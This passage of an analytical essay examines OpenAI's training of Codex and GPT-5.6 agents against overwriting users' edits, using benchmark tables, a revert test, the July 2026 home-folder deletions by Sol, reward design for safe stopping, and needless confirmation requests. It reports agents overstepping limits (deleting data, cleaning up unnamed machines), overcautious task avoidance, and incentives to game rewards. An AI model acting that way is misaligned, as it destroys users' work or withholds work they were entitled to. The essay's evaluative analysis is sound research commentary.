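| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | Avoiding overwrites without extra prompting | No |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | As for Sol | No |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | As for Sol | No |

The scores don't clearly show that training with a simulated user helped. They rose by 0.05 when OpenAI first described the method, barely more than the 0.04 increase one model earlier. The largest increase, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had already trained the previous model with a simulated user, so introducing the method can't explain this increase, although OpenAI may have used it more or improved it.

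GPT-5.3-Codex also arrived with a new prompt in the Codex command-line program, which told the model to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. The prompt is another obvious explanation for the increase. OpenAI later wrote that it had tested and deployed earlier models with additional prompting, but did not say which models. If only the later tests included the prompt, it could account for much of the increase.

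Scores for GPT-5.3-Codex without the new prompt and GPT-5.2-Codex with it would help to separate the explanations, but both are missing. A score of 0.87 for GPT-5.2-Codex with the prompt would suggest that the newer model's training added almost nothing, and the same score for GPT-5.3-Codex without the prompt would suggest that the prompt made almost no difference. Even these scores would not fully isolate the effect of training on conflicting edits, because the two models also differ in other ways.

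A model's ability also affects its score. OpenAI trained all three sizes of GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting, but Luna scored 0.10 below Sol. An agent has to notice that a file has changed, work out who changed it and find a solution that suits both sides. A less capable model will fail at this more often, however strong its tendency to please the user. Some of the earlier rise in the series may therefore come from models getting better at coding.

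The failure rate rises from 12% for GPT-5.5 to 17% for Sol, an increase of about two fifths, though the drop in the success rate looks small. The change is hard to assess because OpenAI does not give the number of test cases. A gap this large would appear by chance about one time in three with 100 cases per model, but hardly ever with 1,000.

### Undoing only its own work

A harder test gave a different ranking. Suppose an agent has spent several hours changing thirty files, while its user has edited four of them. The user then asks the agent to undo its work. Running `git reset --hard` would remove the user's uncommitted edits along with the agent's changes. To undo only its own work, the agent has to keep track of which changes it made.

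OpenAI says agents are especially prone to destructive actions in such clean-up tasks when users or other agents keep changing the same workspace. It trained GPT-5.4 to revert its own changes after long rollouts while protecting a simulated user's work. It then tested several models on difficult cases of this kind, and added GPT-5.5 to the comparison in April.

| Model | Reverted its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
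|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex had the best score on the original test when OpenAI released it, but here it did worse than its predecessor on both measures. Excessive caution would not explain this, since an agent that did nothing would presumably preserve all of the user's work. Training with the simulated user had rewarded the model only for leaving a user's edits alone when they got in its way, and it had apparently learned to do that but not to protect the edits when someone asked it to undo things.

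This shows that the original scores can mislead, because a model can do well on the kind of conflict it practised and badly on a closely related one. Anthropic's cheating model similarly behaved well in chat and badly as an agent. A preservation score of 0.08 is poor however it is defined, but OpenAI does not define the two measures in detail, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

After OpenAI trained for this situation, GPT-5.4 preserved the user's work far more often than earlier models, but it rarely undid its own work perfectly. GPT-5.5 nearly tripled the score for perfect reversion, while the score for preserving the user's work hardly changed. Perhaps GPT-5.4 had learned mainly to be cautious, and GPT-5.5 had become better at telling its own changes from the user's. GPT-5.5 still failed to preserve the user's work in roughly four cases out of ten. OpenAI reports no score on this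 test in its discussion of destructive actions by GPT-5.6.

### Why removal says little about the cause

Even if simulated-user training does reduce overwriting, that would not prove that earlier training caused the overwriting, because training can reduce a behaviour that had another cause.

The Codex models' habit of discarding edits they didn't make could have come from test-based rewards, from training in containers that no one else was using, or from pretraining, since programmers often discard changes they can't explain. Rewarding the models for leaving such edits alone would reduce the habit in all three cases.

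Giving the same conflicting edits to the base model and to versions saved before OpenAI added the simulated user to training would help separate these explanations. OpenAI has published scores only for finished models.

The experiments on cheating support a causal claim because the researchers added the rewarded behaviour and saw other behaviour change with it. For overwriting, OpenAI instead added a remedy, so the scores are evidence about the remedy rather than the cause, and that evidence is mixed.

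### Doing without the cautious prompt

OpenAI dropped the extra prompting so that GPT-5.6 would have more autonomy. The prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex required the agent to consult the user about conflicting edits, which is fine when the user is at the keyboard. But if the user starts a job in the evening and leaves, an agent that meets a conflict twenty minutes later waits until morning with almost nothing done. An agent that works around the edit by itself is more useful, provided it can do so correctly.

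A trained habit also has the advantage of staying with the model when other companies build their own scaffolds around it. A warning in OpenAI's Codex prompt does not protect those companies' users. But OpenAI can change a prompt in an afternoon, while a flaw in the training may last until the next model.

The combined score, which measures how often a model finished a task correctly without overwriting anything, gives some idea of whether the change worked. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. GPT-5.5 avoided overwriting in 88% of cases, so half of those runs must have ended without a correct solution. Sol avoided overwriting slightly less often, and 47% of the runs where it did so ended without a correct solution.

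This fits OpenAI's aim of greater autonomy, though the differences are small. It also shows that the avoidance score means little on its own, because an agent that never touched a file would score a perfect 1.

Training against overwriting did not make Sol more restrained in general, since it still took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. Sol also cleaned up three virtual machines that the user had not named, which is close to what the training was meant to prevent. But the training OpenAI describes used changes injected into a task's workspace, and whole machines with the wrong numbers may have been too different from anything Sol had practised.

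### Retraining after the incidents of July 2026

Within weeks of its release, Sol deleted several users' home folders, even though OpenAI had already trained it to avoid overwriting users' data. That training may well have prevented other losses, but it evidently did not teach Sol to check what HOME contained before deleting it.

OpenAI's first measures, in July, did not change the model. According to Daily News, the August fix combined more safety training by reinforcement learning with a new instruction and stronger checks.

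This combination makes sense for users, who benefit whichever part works. But if the deletions stopped, it would be impossible to tell whether the instruction, the checks or the retraining was responsible. The losses were also so rare that a few weeks without one would be weak evidence that anything had worked. OpenAI could test the retrained model in simulation with the new instruction and checks switched off, but the reports of the fix include no such result.

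After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also said it was extending graders that reward safe stopping to more tasks. The reward for stopping is hard to set. Suppose a solution earns 1, a safe stop earns 0.3, a failure earns 0, and the model can solve a task honestly in one attempt out of five. An honest attempt then earns 0.2 on average, which is less than the reward for stopping, so training teaches the model to give up on a task it could have learned to solve.

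Rewarding a stop only on impossible tasks would avoid this, but the developer would have to know which tasks those are, which is hard when some become impossible by accident. A grader could instead judge the quality of the agent's report, for example by checking whether it correctly identified the missing file or broken connection. That would work in more cases, but the model would then be trained to satisfy a new grader, which would have its own weaknesses.

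In an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The pause was a sensible precaution if Anthropic suspected that some environments rewarded bad behaviour, but it does not show that they did. Anthropic could provide evidence by training two otherwise identical versions of a model, one with the original environments and one with corrected ones, and publishing how often each took destructive actions.

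### The cost of too much caution

Every reward for restraint can also produce an agent that avoids work. OpenAI is aware of this and has built a test for agents that ask for confirmation when the task is clear and no rule requires them to ask. It describes these requests as a way of avoiding the task. OpenAI found them in GPT-5.1 Thinking and, in its work on GPT-5.4, listed them among deceptive behaviours.

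The word "deceptive" fits a question that the agent presents as necessary but uses to end the turn without doing the work. In other cases, the agent may be unsure. OpenAI uses the new test to check whether a monitor can recognise the behaviour from the model's reasoning, so the published scores do not show how often each model asks needlessly. It is therefore unclear whether the training against overwriting made GPT-5.6 more or less inclined to ask needless questions.

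Needless questions can also reduce safety. Users already approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests, and an agent that asks about every temporary file will teach them to approve without reading. They are then likely to approve requests that matter too, such as one involving a live database.

OpenAI handles confirmations differently when a model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Until GPT-5.4, it trained models on a single policy for when to ask. It then began training them to follow a policy written in the developer's instructions, alongside OpenAI's own rules for high-risk actions, so that it could update the rules quickly and developers could adapt them. Sol scored 0.98 on asking before financial transactions and 0.93 on general confirmations, close to earlier models' scores.

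OpenAI moved the rules for confirmation out of the model's training and into the prompt, and a few months later moved protection against overwriting from the prompt into training. Both choices are defensible. When an agent should ask for confirmation depends on the user and the job, and a bank will want it to ask more often than someone building a hobby website will. Hardly anyone wants an agent to discard a colleague's work, so there is less reason to leave that protection to the prompt.
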